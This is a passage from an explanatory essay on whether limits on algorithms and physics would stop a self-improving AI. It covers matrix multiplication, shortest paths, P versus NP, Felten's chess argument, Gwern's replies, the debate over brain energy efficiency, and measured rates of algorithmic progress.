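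*Gaussian Elimination Is Not Optimal*, a 1969 paper by Volker Strassen, gave a better method. The textbook way to multiply two-by-two grids takes eight multiplications, while Strassen's takes seven and some extra additions. Larger grids split into four blocks, and the blocks multiply by the same recipe. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. Later improvements brought it to 2.376 by the end of the 1980s and to about 2.3713 by 2024.

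The result has *n*² entries, so no method can take fewer than about *n*² steps. For general algorithms, nobody has proved a lower bound with an exponent above 2. One participant in the LessWrong discussions thought that an exponent just under 2.4 left little room for improvement. For grids with 10,000 rows, however, *n*^2.3713 is about 30 times as large as *n*².

That factor is theoretical, and constant factors matter a great deal here. The methods with the lowest exponents would beat Strassen's only on grids far larger than any computer could store, so nobody uses them. This gives the sceptic some support, since fifty years of lowering the exponent after Strassen has done almost nothing for practical computing. It also means that known methods for practical sizes are not close to any proven limit, so matrix multiplication is not an example of a standard algorithm shown to be near optimal.

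### Shortest paths and Dijkstra's algorithm

In 2025 a new algorithm beat Dijkstra's algorithm at finding the shortest route from one starting point to every other junction on a road map. Many computer scientists had thought that Dijkstra's might never be beaten. Edsger Dijkstra published his algorithm in 1959. It repeatedly picks the nearest junction that it hasn't yet dealt with, fixes its distance from the start, and updates the distances of its neighbours. On a map with *n* junctions and *m* one-way road links, the best version takes about *m* + *n* log *n* steps.

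Because the algorithm always picks the nearest remaining junction, it in effect sorts the junctions by distance. Sorting by comparison takes about *n* log *n* steps, and for four decades this looked like a natural limit. Ran Duan of Tsinghua University and colleagues beat this limit with an algorithm that takes about *m* × (log *n*)^(2/3) steps, which is faster when the map has few links per junction. They realised that finding the distances doesn't require sorting the junctions. Their algorithm picks out a small set of important junctions at the edge of the explored region and works outwards from those, so it avoids sorting the whole edge.

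The bound on sorting is correct, but people had only assumed that it applied to shortest paths. A year earlier, Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues had proved that Dijkstra's algorithm, with a suitable way of storing the junctions, is essentially the best possible on every map for the task of listing the junctions in order of distance. The two results are compatible because they concern slightly different tasks.

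Navigation software has little to gain from the new method. For a map with a million junctions and three million links, the old formula gives about 23 million steps and the new one about 22 million, ignoring constant factors. The new algorithm's constant factor is probably worse because the algorithm is more complicated. This favours the sceptic on practical speed. But the new method is still a reason not to treat a long-standing algorithm as a proven limit, especially since this problem is one of the most studied in the field.

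### How few strong lower bounds exist

The table compares the growth of the best known method for each problem with that of the proven minimum. The last column gives their ratio at a particular problem size. Except for sorting, the ratio ignores constant factors, so it shows how much improvement the proofs allow, which may be far more than anyone could achieve.

| Problem | Best known method | Proven minimum | Room that the proofs leave |
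|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting *n* items by comparison | Close to log₂(*n*!) | log₂(*n*!) | At most 2.5 per cent for a million items |
| Greatest common divisor of *n*-digit numbers | *n* × (log *n*)² | *n* | About 400-fold for a million digits |
| Multiplying *n* × *n* matrices | *n*^2.3713 | *n*² | About 30-fold for 10,000 rows |
| Linear programming, *n* variables and *n* constraints | About *n*^2.37, times a factor for precision | *n*² | At least 30-fold for 10,000 variables |
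| Shortest paths, *n* junctions and *m* links | *m* × (log *n*)^(2/3) | *m* | About 7-fold for a million junctions |

Except for the sorting bound, these minimums are just the time it takes to read the input or write the output. The sorting bound comes from an argument about what else an algorithm must do.

Strong lower bounds are rare because a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm, while finding a better algorithm takes only one good idea. In the 1940s Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* bits needs a circuit with around 2^*n*/*n* logic gates. Yet for specific functions that people can write down and compute efficiently, the best general lower bound anyone had proved by 2022 was about 3.1*n* gates. With 1,000 bits of input, that is about 3,100 gates, while Shannon's figure for a typical function has about 300 digits.

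Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on an *n* × *n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. But nobody has proved a similar limit for most of the problems that would matter to an AI trying to improve its own code.

For those problems, the evidence is usually that many able people have searched for a better algorithm and failed. *The Girl Who Proved P = NP*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, quotes a joke from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. An engineer who can't find a fast algorithm, and can't prove that none exists, tells the boss, "I can’t find an efficient algorithm, but neither can all these famous people."

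The failure of famous researchers to find better algorithms is evidence that none exist, but it can mislead. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take quadrillions of years. A team of volunteers factored it in 1994, using many computers and an algorithm that nobody had in 1977. People looked for a fast and certain test of whether a number is prime for so long that some doubted one existed, until Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002. Human experts' failure is even weaker evidence about what a much more capable designer could find.

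### P versus NP

The rest of the objection depends on a conjecture about a family of hard problems. For example, a salesman has to visit 50 cities and return home, and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. If someone gives him such a route, he can check it in a minute by adding up the distances. To find one by trying every possibility, he would have to check about 3 × 10^62 routes.

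NP is the class of yes-or-no problems like this one, where a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether the reverse is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that "fast" here means that the algorithm always gives the right answer and that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. He adds that other definitions are reasonable, including ones that allow algorithms to use randomness or to work only on most inputs, and that many of them are better for particular purposes.

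The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these, whether or not it is in NP.

Self-improvement could run into such problems in ordinary ways. A processor has a few very fast storage slots, and two values that a program needs at the same moment can't share one. If each value is drawn as a dot and conflicting values are linked, assigning the slots means colouring the dots so that no two linked dots share a colour. Using the fewest colours is NP-hard in general. The shortest-route problem comes up in circuit manufacture, for instance when a machine has to visit thousands of points on a board. JoshuaZ worried that an AI would find each new round of hardware and software design harder than the last, because the designs would get bigger and the difficulty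 would grow much faster than their size.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. In a poll that William Gasarch published in 2019, 88 per cent of respondents said so. Aaronson argues in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* that experience has tested this belief many times. Researchers have proved tens of thousands of problems to be NP-complete, from airline scheduling to winning at Super Mario Bros., and have found fast algorithms for tens of thousands of others. If even one problem had turned up in both groups, P and NP would be equal, but none has. This is a good reason to believe the conjecture, but it isn't a proof, and theorists have shown that several of their standard techniques can't prove it.

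### What P ≠ NP would mean for self-improvement

If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem exactly in a number of steps below some fixed power of the input size. An AI could still make very large gains without such an algorithm.

One example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that meet a list of conditions. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. If each condition involves three variables, the best randomised method known by 2019 needs around 1.307^100 steps, about 400 billion. Its running time still grows exponentially, which is consistent with P ≠ NP, but with 100 variables it is around three billion billion times faster than trying every combination.

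The conjecture also doesn't establish how hard typical cases are. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. The points came from a chip-making application, the sort of task JoshuaZ had in mind. Nobody could solve some other cases of similar size exactly, but an AI would only have to deal with the ones that actually come up. It could also accept approximate solutions, although for some problems even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. The essayist Gwern lists further replies, such as that a small advantage on individual tasks can have large consequences.

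A proof of the opposite, P = NP, would not guarantee an explosion either. The polynomial-time algorithm might need *n*^100 steps, which is too many to run even when *n* is 10.

Sceptics therefore often need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The LessWrong post *Many Common Problems Are NP-Hard and Why That Matters for AI* states as fact that optimal solutions to such problems take exponentially more computing. That is close to the exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that the time needed to solve satisfiability with three variables per condition grows exponentially with the number of variables. P could differ from NP even if this hypothesis is false, because some growth rates are faster than any fixed power but slower than an exponential.

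If a still stronger version of that hypothesis is true, some textbook algorithms are near optimal. One example is the standard method for computing edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. It takes about *n*² steps for texts of *n* letters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a faster method, for example one with *n*^1.99 steps, would give an algorithm for satisfiability that the stronger hypothesis rules out. Researchers have since proved similar results for many other everyday problems. These results are probably the best modern support for the objection, and they cover far more problems than the sorting bound does, but they all depend on the stronger hypothesis, which experts doubt more than they doubt P ≠ NP.

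If P ≠ NP, a self-improving AI would lack one powerful shortcut, a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems. With such an algorithm, it could directly find the smallest circuit that reproduces a given set of data, because a proposed circuit is easy to check. It could look for compact designs for parts of itself in the same way. Without the algorithm, it has to rely, as human engineers do, on methods that work well in many cases but come with no guarantee. The search for a better design may then take a long time, but we can't infer from this how good a design it can find.

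JoshuaZ eventually came to a similar view. Another user had pointed out that the hard problems an AI meets in practice would have regularities it could exploit. JoshuaZ later read a technical paper suggesting that random cases of many NP-complete problems are much easier than the worst ones, and wrote that the two points together undermined the case for a software barrier to FOOM. In other threads, participants still defended the narrower claim that an AI confined to ordinary computers would probably have to improve its hardware as well as its software.

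## Whether limits on algorithms are limits on intelligence

Lower bounds limit what an AI can do only if thinking consists of finding exact solutions to precisely defined problems. A typical lower bound applies to algorithms that give the right answer for every possible input. A doctor who diagnoses 95 per cent of patients correctly isn't running such an algorithm, and neither is a neural network, which learns from examples to give answers that are usually right for the kinds of input it receives.

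Proofs about exact answers and worst cases therefore constrain a learning system very little. A sceptic can still argue from experience that extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, even to a machine that learns and approximates. Computer chess is the usual example, because records of playing strength and computing power go back decades.

### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onwards, and they rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period, computing power grew exponentially and, by his account, the algorithms improved at a similar rate.

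Chess uses the Elo rating system, in which the expected result depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points. That is 64 per cent for a rating lead of 100, 76 per cent for 200, and 91 per cent for 400.

In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten puts the historical gain at about 50 points a year. Computing power doubled about every 18 months, so if hardware had been the only cause, each doubling would have added 75 points. Better algorithms accounted for part of the gain, so hardware alone must have added less than 75. If each doubling adds a fixed number of points, each equal improvement requires more additional hardware than the last. If going from one processor to two adds 50 points, a machine with a million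 processors needs another million for the next 50.

Felten suggests that designing machines may be like this. He assumes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, a machine that scores 1,000 on some scale might gain 3 units a year, and one that scores a million would gain only 6. Intelligence then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, where *T* is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but does not claim to know that machine design has them.

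As with Bostrom's formula, the result depends heavily on the units. Suppose the first machine improves its successor by 3 per cent a year instead of 3 units, and the second, which scores a million, by 6 per cent. The second then gains 60,000 units a year, and growth is faster than exponential, even though design skill still rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Chip engineers did achieve percentage gains, but only with ever more staff. We can't tell from chess ratings which version fits AI design.

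Felten also points out that the shape of the curve depends on the rating scale. A straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve if we convert each rating to 10^(rating/400), which he calls ExpElo. At 50 Elo points a year, ExpElo doubles about every 2.4 years, and both scales predict the same results. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. These are sensible reasons for using Elo to describe players, but they don't show that an extra 100 points adds the same amount to anything outside chess. One reader objected that chess only ranks players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought the error rate was a natural measure for tasks such as image recognition.

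Felten uses that measure in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. An AI adds no value to a task until its error rate falls below the human rate, and after that most of the possible gain comes quickly. If people make errors in 8 per cent of cases, and the AI starts at that rate and halves it every year, it achieves seven-eighths of the possible gain within three years. Over decades, this looks like a single step up. He acknowledges that better performance on one task might help with others.

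This is a serious qualification for AI research, because it involves long chains of steps. A system that makes a fatal error in 1 per cent of steps completes a 100-step project 37 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An improvement that looks negligible when each step is scored separately can therefore more than double the number of completed projects.

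Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten considers a simplified player who chooses a wrong move 1 per cent of the time in games that last fifty moves. The player errs in about half of its games and plays the rest perfectly. It would score at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, so its rating would be within 200 points of the maximum. Felten put perfect play at around 3,600, based on Kenneth Regan's research on the errors of chess programs. The best program on his graph, Stockfish, was at about 3,400, and he expected progress to level off within a few years. The strongest programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, as we would expect near a ceiling. But the ceiling is far above human ability. A rating of 3,600 is about 700 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player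 ever, who could expect to score less than 2 per cent against perfect play.

### The curve of capability

Some sceptics of FOOM think the chess pattern holds generally, so that each significant gain in capability takes a doubling of resources. For example, a programmer can build something noticeably better in two years than in one, but one extra day makes no noticeable difference. Each advance in rocketry took many times more energy and labour than the one before. Across the animal kingdom, each step up in mental ability takes many times more neurons.

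In the 1990s the strongest computer Go programs relied on knowledge that programmers had written in by hand, and some played no better on a faster computer. In the following decade programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that do best. After that, each doubling of computing power added a roughly constant amount to playing strength. So the algorithm determined whether extra computing power helped. An AI that found a comparable idea for its own design could make all its existing hardware more useful, and a curve fitted to the old method wouldn't predict that improvement.

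Humans are the strongest apparent counterexample to the rule. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over five or six million years, which is fewer than two doublings, yet the species went from a small niche to dominating the planet. Defenders of the rule reply that apes already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning, and lacked only symbolic thought, which made all their other abilities more useful once they gained it. They see no comparable gap in AI, because researchers have worked on every promising ability at once. It is hard to verify that no such gap exists, since a missing ability may be obvious only after somebody supplies it.

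### A thousandfold gain and exponential difficulty

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies to the wider argument from computational difficulty. He says the argument depends on a chain of premises: most important tasks belong to hard classes of problem, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals; solving these cases brings only slightly larger rewards; and those rewards have only small long-term effects. The argument fails if any premise is false, and Gwern thinks all of them are false or doubtful.

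Gwern criticises an argument by the technologist Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes that each designer starts from nothing with a fixed amount of computing, but a real designer can start from the current system and acquire more machines.

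Gwern replies that, because of constant factors, two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently. Careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. How much this helps depends on how fast the difficulty grows. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, a thousandfold speed-up raises the largest *n* an agent can handle by only about 10, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table shows the effect for an agent that could previously handle problems of size 100.

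| Steps needed | Largest problem after a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| *n*² | About 3,160 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 |
| 1.1^*n* | About 172 |
| 2^*n* | About 110 |

Ten extra units can be decisive near a threshold. An attacker who can test 2^50 secret keys has a 1 in 64 chance of finding a 56-bit key. With a computer a thousand times faster, the attacker can test every possible key. Both computers are useless against a 128-bit key. Ten units are also valuable when each one is useful on its own. If every doubling of speed adds 50 Elo points to a game-playing program, ten doublings add 500, and the faster program scores about 95 per cent against the old one.

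Whether self-improvement continues depends on how much the ten units help the AI make further gains. Suppose each extra unit of *n* lets an AI find improvements that double its speed. Ten units then give another thousandfold speed-up, which gives ten more units, and so on indefinitely. If each unit multiplies speed by only 1.5, ten units give a 58-fold speed-up. That adds about 5.9 units, the next round adds 3.4, and the total levels off at around 24. Both outcomes are compatible with exponential difficulty, because it doesn't determine how much solving a larger problem helps the designer.

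A better algorithm can help much more than raw speed. For a satisfiability problem with *n* variables, the randomised method mentioned earlier cuts the number of steps from 2^*n* to about 1.307^*n*. In the same number of steps, it can handle about 2.6 times as many variables, so an agent limited to 100 could handle about 259. Both methods take exponential time, so the problem is classed as hard whichever one the agent uses.

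### Avoiding the hard version of a problem

Gwern also argues that an agent can often accept an approximate answer. By 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, which shows that a problem can be intractable and still have good practical solutions. Some problems need an exact answer, since an almost correct encryption key won't decrypt a message. The tour also gives the sceptic some support, because on tasks where approximate solutions are already this good, a superintelligence would have little left to gain. It could shorten this tour by less than a twentieth of one per cent.

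The point about typical cases, which JoshuaZ came to accept, applies to planning too. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, excluding the time taken to translate it into that form. Chess and Go are also intractable in the worst case, yet computers play both far better than people. These results are strong evidence against a barrier at human level. But nobody knows how much regularity an AI could exploit in the problem of designing better AI, and good results on planning don't guarantee there is much.

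An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A robot that can't find its way around a warehouse as well as a worker can follow barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for poorer vision. An AI researcher who can't find the best possible neural network can choose a different design that is easier to train. Lower bounds give almost no information about such changes, because each bound applies to a problem that someone has already defined. This reply is weakened by the fact that nobody knows how many useful reformulations remain.

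If difficulty grows too fast for one computer, an AI may be able to use more of them. Gwern notes that Naam's calculations mostly hold computing resources fixed, and that nobody has reached the limit of how much computing people could do on Earth. He also points out that an operator can copy a trained program to another computer, whereas producing a world-class human Go player takes millions of children and at least fifteen years of training. His argument refutes the claim that AI would have little effect on the world unless it could solve larger problems than people can. It supports FOOM less strongly, because somebody has to buy or build the machines. It also doesn't answer a sceptic who claims only that software improvements on fixed hardware will run out.

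Gwern's last main reply is that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, which gave it an expected score of 94 per cent against Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws and treat that as the chance of winning each game, Komodo wins a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. A player with only a 55 per cent chance of winning each game wins a five-game match 59 per cent of the time, but a 1,001-game match more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

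This is a convincing argument about power and competition. A company or country with a slightly better AI might outcompete its rivals even if the AI never improved again. But it isn't evidence that improvement will accelerate, since winning more games doesn't make the next gain in playing strength easier. A competitive advantage speeds up self-improvement only if the winner can spend the proceeds on research.

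### Universal problem solvers and the no-free-lunch theorem

Theorists have described algorithms that are optimal for very large classes of problems, which might seem to leave a self-improving AI nothing to improve. Levin's universal search, described earlier, is one example. In 2002 Marcus Hutter published a method that also covers well-defined problems whose answers are hard to check. It searches all possible proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem correctly within a stated time, while running the fastest program it has found so far. On large inputs it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus the time needed to calculate the time limits and a fixed start-up time.

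Like the constant in Levin's search, the start-up time of Hutter's method grows exponentially, in this case with the length of the shortest suitable proof, which makes the method useless in practice. Almost all the practical gains come from reducing the constants that these theorems ignore. If experience lets an AI rule out all but one in a million candidate programs, it finds a solution a million times faster, yet it may do no better than Levin's search by the theoretical standard. The theorems therefore leave open whether self-improvement soon stops, because they allow such speedups but include no method for learning which programs to rule out.

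The no-free-lunch theorem has led some people to the opposite worry, that general intelligence is impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, three closed boxes might each hold a coin or be empty, which allows eight arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, so no order of opening them is better than any other.

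François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that intelligence is always specialised and that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He pointed out that most of the worlds the theorem averages over have no patterns. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, for example, a thousand heads in a row would give no reason to expect another head.

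A simple rule for learning from coin flips, which Yudkowsky attributes to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace, does much better in a world with regularities. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about two in three. It learns the bias of any coin but misses patterns such as strict alternation, which people notice easily. People are therefore more general predictors than the rule, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why a machine couldn't be more general still. His extreme case is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that favours simple programs as explanations of what it observes. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, but no real computer can run it.

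I think Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, because an AI only has to handle the regularities of one world. His reply shows that some learners are more general than others. How many resources it would take to build a more general one is a separate question, which the theorem doesn't help answer.

### Whether the human brain is near its physical limits

Sceptics can also cite the physics of computing as a possible ceiling on intelligence. Erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny amount of energy. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than this limit allows, and he took this as evidence that engineers could build machines far more efficient than people.

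Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, disputed the claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). His earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* explains why the claim matters for an intelligence explosion. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could keep improving at normal rates for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, and an intelligence explosion might achieve those gains much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the available improvement.

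Cannell calculates that reliable operations need about one electronvolt per bit, which is more than the Landauer minimum. He treats each connection between neurons as performing something like a multiplication, which he calculates takes around 100,000 charge carriers at 8-bit precision. After adding the energy that signals lose along the brain's wiring, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size.

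In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied that these are engineering constraints, not laws of physics. A computer can recover part of the energy that represents a bit, so high reliability doesn't raise the minimum energy needed to erase it. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than a third of an electronvolt, while Cannell's analogue version needs about 6,000. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which can't recover that energy, and agreed that he should state this more carefully.

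A prize contest later that year looked further at the energy lost in wires. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser highlights a calculation that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of the theoretical minimum Cannell had proposed. The physicist Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, argued that Cannell was wrong to treat a wire as a row of tiny cells that copy a bit from one to the next. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had been sympathetic to Cannell but became much more sceptical.

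Two physicists had expressed similar doubts. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who had helped prove the no-free-lunch theorem, expected the machinery that sends a bit along a neuron to be very far from the theoretical limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). These informal opinions agree with the more detailed criticism. Cannell's case for a fundamental limit near the brain's level looks weak, though he may still be right that conventional chips have limited room to improve.

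Even if Cannell were right about energy, the limit would apply to each operation, not to the size of the machine. By his figures, the brain uses about 10 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply 100 million equally efficient machines. He also calculates that a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster would need around 10 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a dollar an hour. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but its energy use wouldn't make it impractical. Cannell's stronger argument is that chips take time to produce. He noted in 2023 that Nvidia made fewer than a million top-end processors a year. Production has grown a lot since then, but an AI still can't expand its hardware as quickly as it can copy a file.

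Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues against Foom, a narrower idea than an intelligence explosion. He defines it as a rise from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within hours or days. He considers that unlikely, but expects AI to transform the world through fast and mostly continuous progress.

The energy dispute also doesn't settle how efficiently the brain learns. Two computers can use the same energy per operation while one needs a thousand times as many operations to learn a skill. Cannell's long essay doesn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software, and he later called his argument on that point "softer and less quantitative". He estimates that thirty years of human experience amounts to about 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that OpenAI's GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times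 as many.

Part of that gap comes from how developers choose to use computing power. Cannell points out that roughly the same amount can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data, or a model a hundred times smaller for much longer. The smaller model ends up with more knowledge than any person, but in his view GPT-4 still lacked much of an expert's ability to handle new problems. A person can become an expert from far less data, so better learning methods than GPT-4's must be possible. The brain doesn't show how far a method could surpass its own, or how long it would take to find one.

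## How fast algorithms have in fact improved

Nobody can predict how long it would take to find a better way of learning, but researchers have measured how quickly algorithms have improved for textbook problems, commercial planning software and the training of AI models. The objection that algorithms are already close to optimal fits the textbook problems much better than the other two.

### Textbook problems

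A fair test needs a broad sample, because some algorithms have improved enormously and others never have. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) drew their sample from 57 textbooks in eleven areas of computer science and traced 113 problems through more than 1,100 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it always gave an exact answer and lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time.

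One of these problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first method, from 1977, took about *n*³ steps for a list of *n* numbers. By 1982 other methods had reduced this to about *n*. For a list of a million numbers, that is about a trillion times fewer steps. The growth rate can't be lowered further, because any method has to read all *n* numbers.

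Just under half of the problems showed little or no improvement, even at large sizes. But 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because researchers replaced an exponential algorithm with one whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The table shows how much the results depend on that size. An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly saves more steps on bigger problems.

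| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Share that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 1 million | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 billion | 28 per cent | 43 per cent |

At 15 per cent a year, an algorithm takes five years to double in speed. Progress has also slowed. During the 1970s researchers improved the algorithms for 34 per cent of the problems known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this may be because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, the easy discoveries were gone, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

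Later work on much the same set of problems supports the first of these explanations. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), Li, Lynch and colleagues report that around half of the problems already have an exact algorithm with the best possible growth rate. A related survey, *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), puts the share at 64 per cent. These figures are the best measured support for the near-optimal objection. They are consistent with strong lower bounds being rare, because many of these limits are as simple as the one on Grenander's problem. In Li and colleagues' sample, 35 per cent of the problems have an exact algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

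Li and colleagues also weaken the reply that an AI can settle for approximate answers. Only about a fifth of the 118 problems they examined had gained much from approximation algorithms with a guaranteed limit on the error. They infer that AI systems, which approximate by nature, will often lack such guarantees too. This is a reasonable warning about reliability but weaker evidence about usefulness, since engineers rely on many methods that have no good guarantee, including the one that found the near-perfect tour of 1.9 million cities.

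### Solvers for planning problems

Sherry and Thompson record no improvement when one exponential algorithm replaces another, because the worst cases remain out of reach at large sizes. Their method can therefore miss large practical gains, as it does in integer programming, which is NP-hard. Integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft to routes.

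Commercial solvers for mixed-integer programming have nevertheless improved very quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a comparison of successive versions on 1,892 problems, with the hardware held fixed. The software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of roughly 700,000-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar estimate of 780,000-fold for 1991 to 2015, and puts the hardware gain over nearly the same period at about 570,000-fold. Multiplied together, the software and hardware gains give a speedup of about 450 billion, enough to cut 14,000 years of computing to one second.

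The largest single jump between versions was almost tenfold, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). It came when programmers added cutting planes, extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had described such cuts about forty years earlier, in the late 1950s. An AI that searched old literature for neglected ideas might find more gains like this, but they would end once it had used up those ideas.

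Progress since then looks slower. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speed-up since the early 2000s, including hardware, at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. But progress continues, even for ordinary linear programming. *cuPDLPx* (2025), a solver that runs on graphics processors, is about three to seven times as fast as its predecessor, depending on the accuracy required and on whether another program simplifies the problem first.

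Satisfiability solvers have a similar history. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) ran modern solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Much of the gain came from solvers that learn a new condition from each dead end to avoid repeating it.

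These are famous successes, which tend to exaggerate the usual pace. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined broader evidence from satisfiability, board games, factoring, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Katja Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. In satisfiability competitions, which publish results for every entrant, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year. Surveys that chose their problems after the fact found much faster progress, so she regarded many of her figures as optimistic.

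Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, which is odd because different people work on them. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and that better computers let researchers try more of them. If so, an AI confined to fixed hardware would find improvements more slowly than past progress would lead us to expect, however clever it was.

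### How to measure progress in AI training

The usual measure of algorithmic progress in AI is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If a developer can match last year's model with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

To estimate how fast algorithms have improved, researchers first have to remove the effect of bigger computers. Suppose a company trained two models by the same method in 2020. One used 100 units of computing and scored 50 on a test, and the other used 1,000 units and scored 60. In 2022, a new model scores 60 with only 100 units. Extra computing can't explain the improvement, so researchers attribute a tenfold gain to software, or about 3.2-fold a year.

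"Software" here includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Separating the two requires training a model with the old method on the new data. If that model scores 57, then 7 of the 10 points came from data. On this scale, 7 points equal a fivefold gain in efficiency, which leaves only a twofold gain from the method.

Few researchers can run such experiments on large models, so most rely on published results. They either draw a line through the models that reached a given score, or fit a statistical formula to many models' scores, computing budgets and release dates. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted such a formula and estimated that efficiency in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had tripled every year. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

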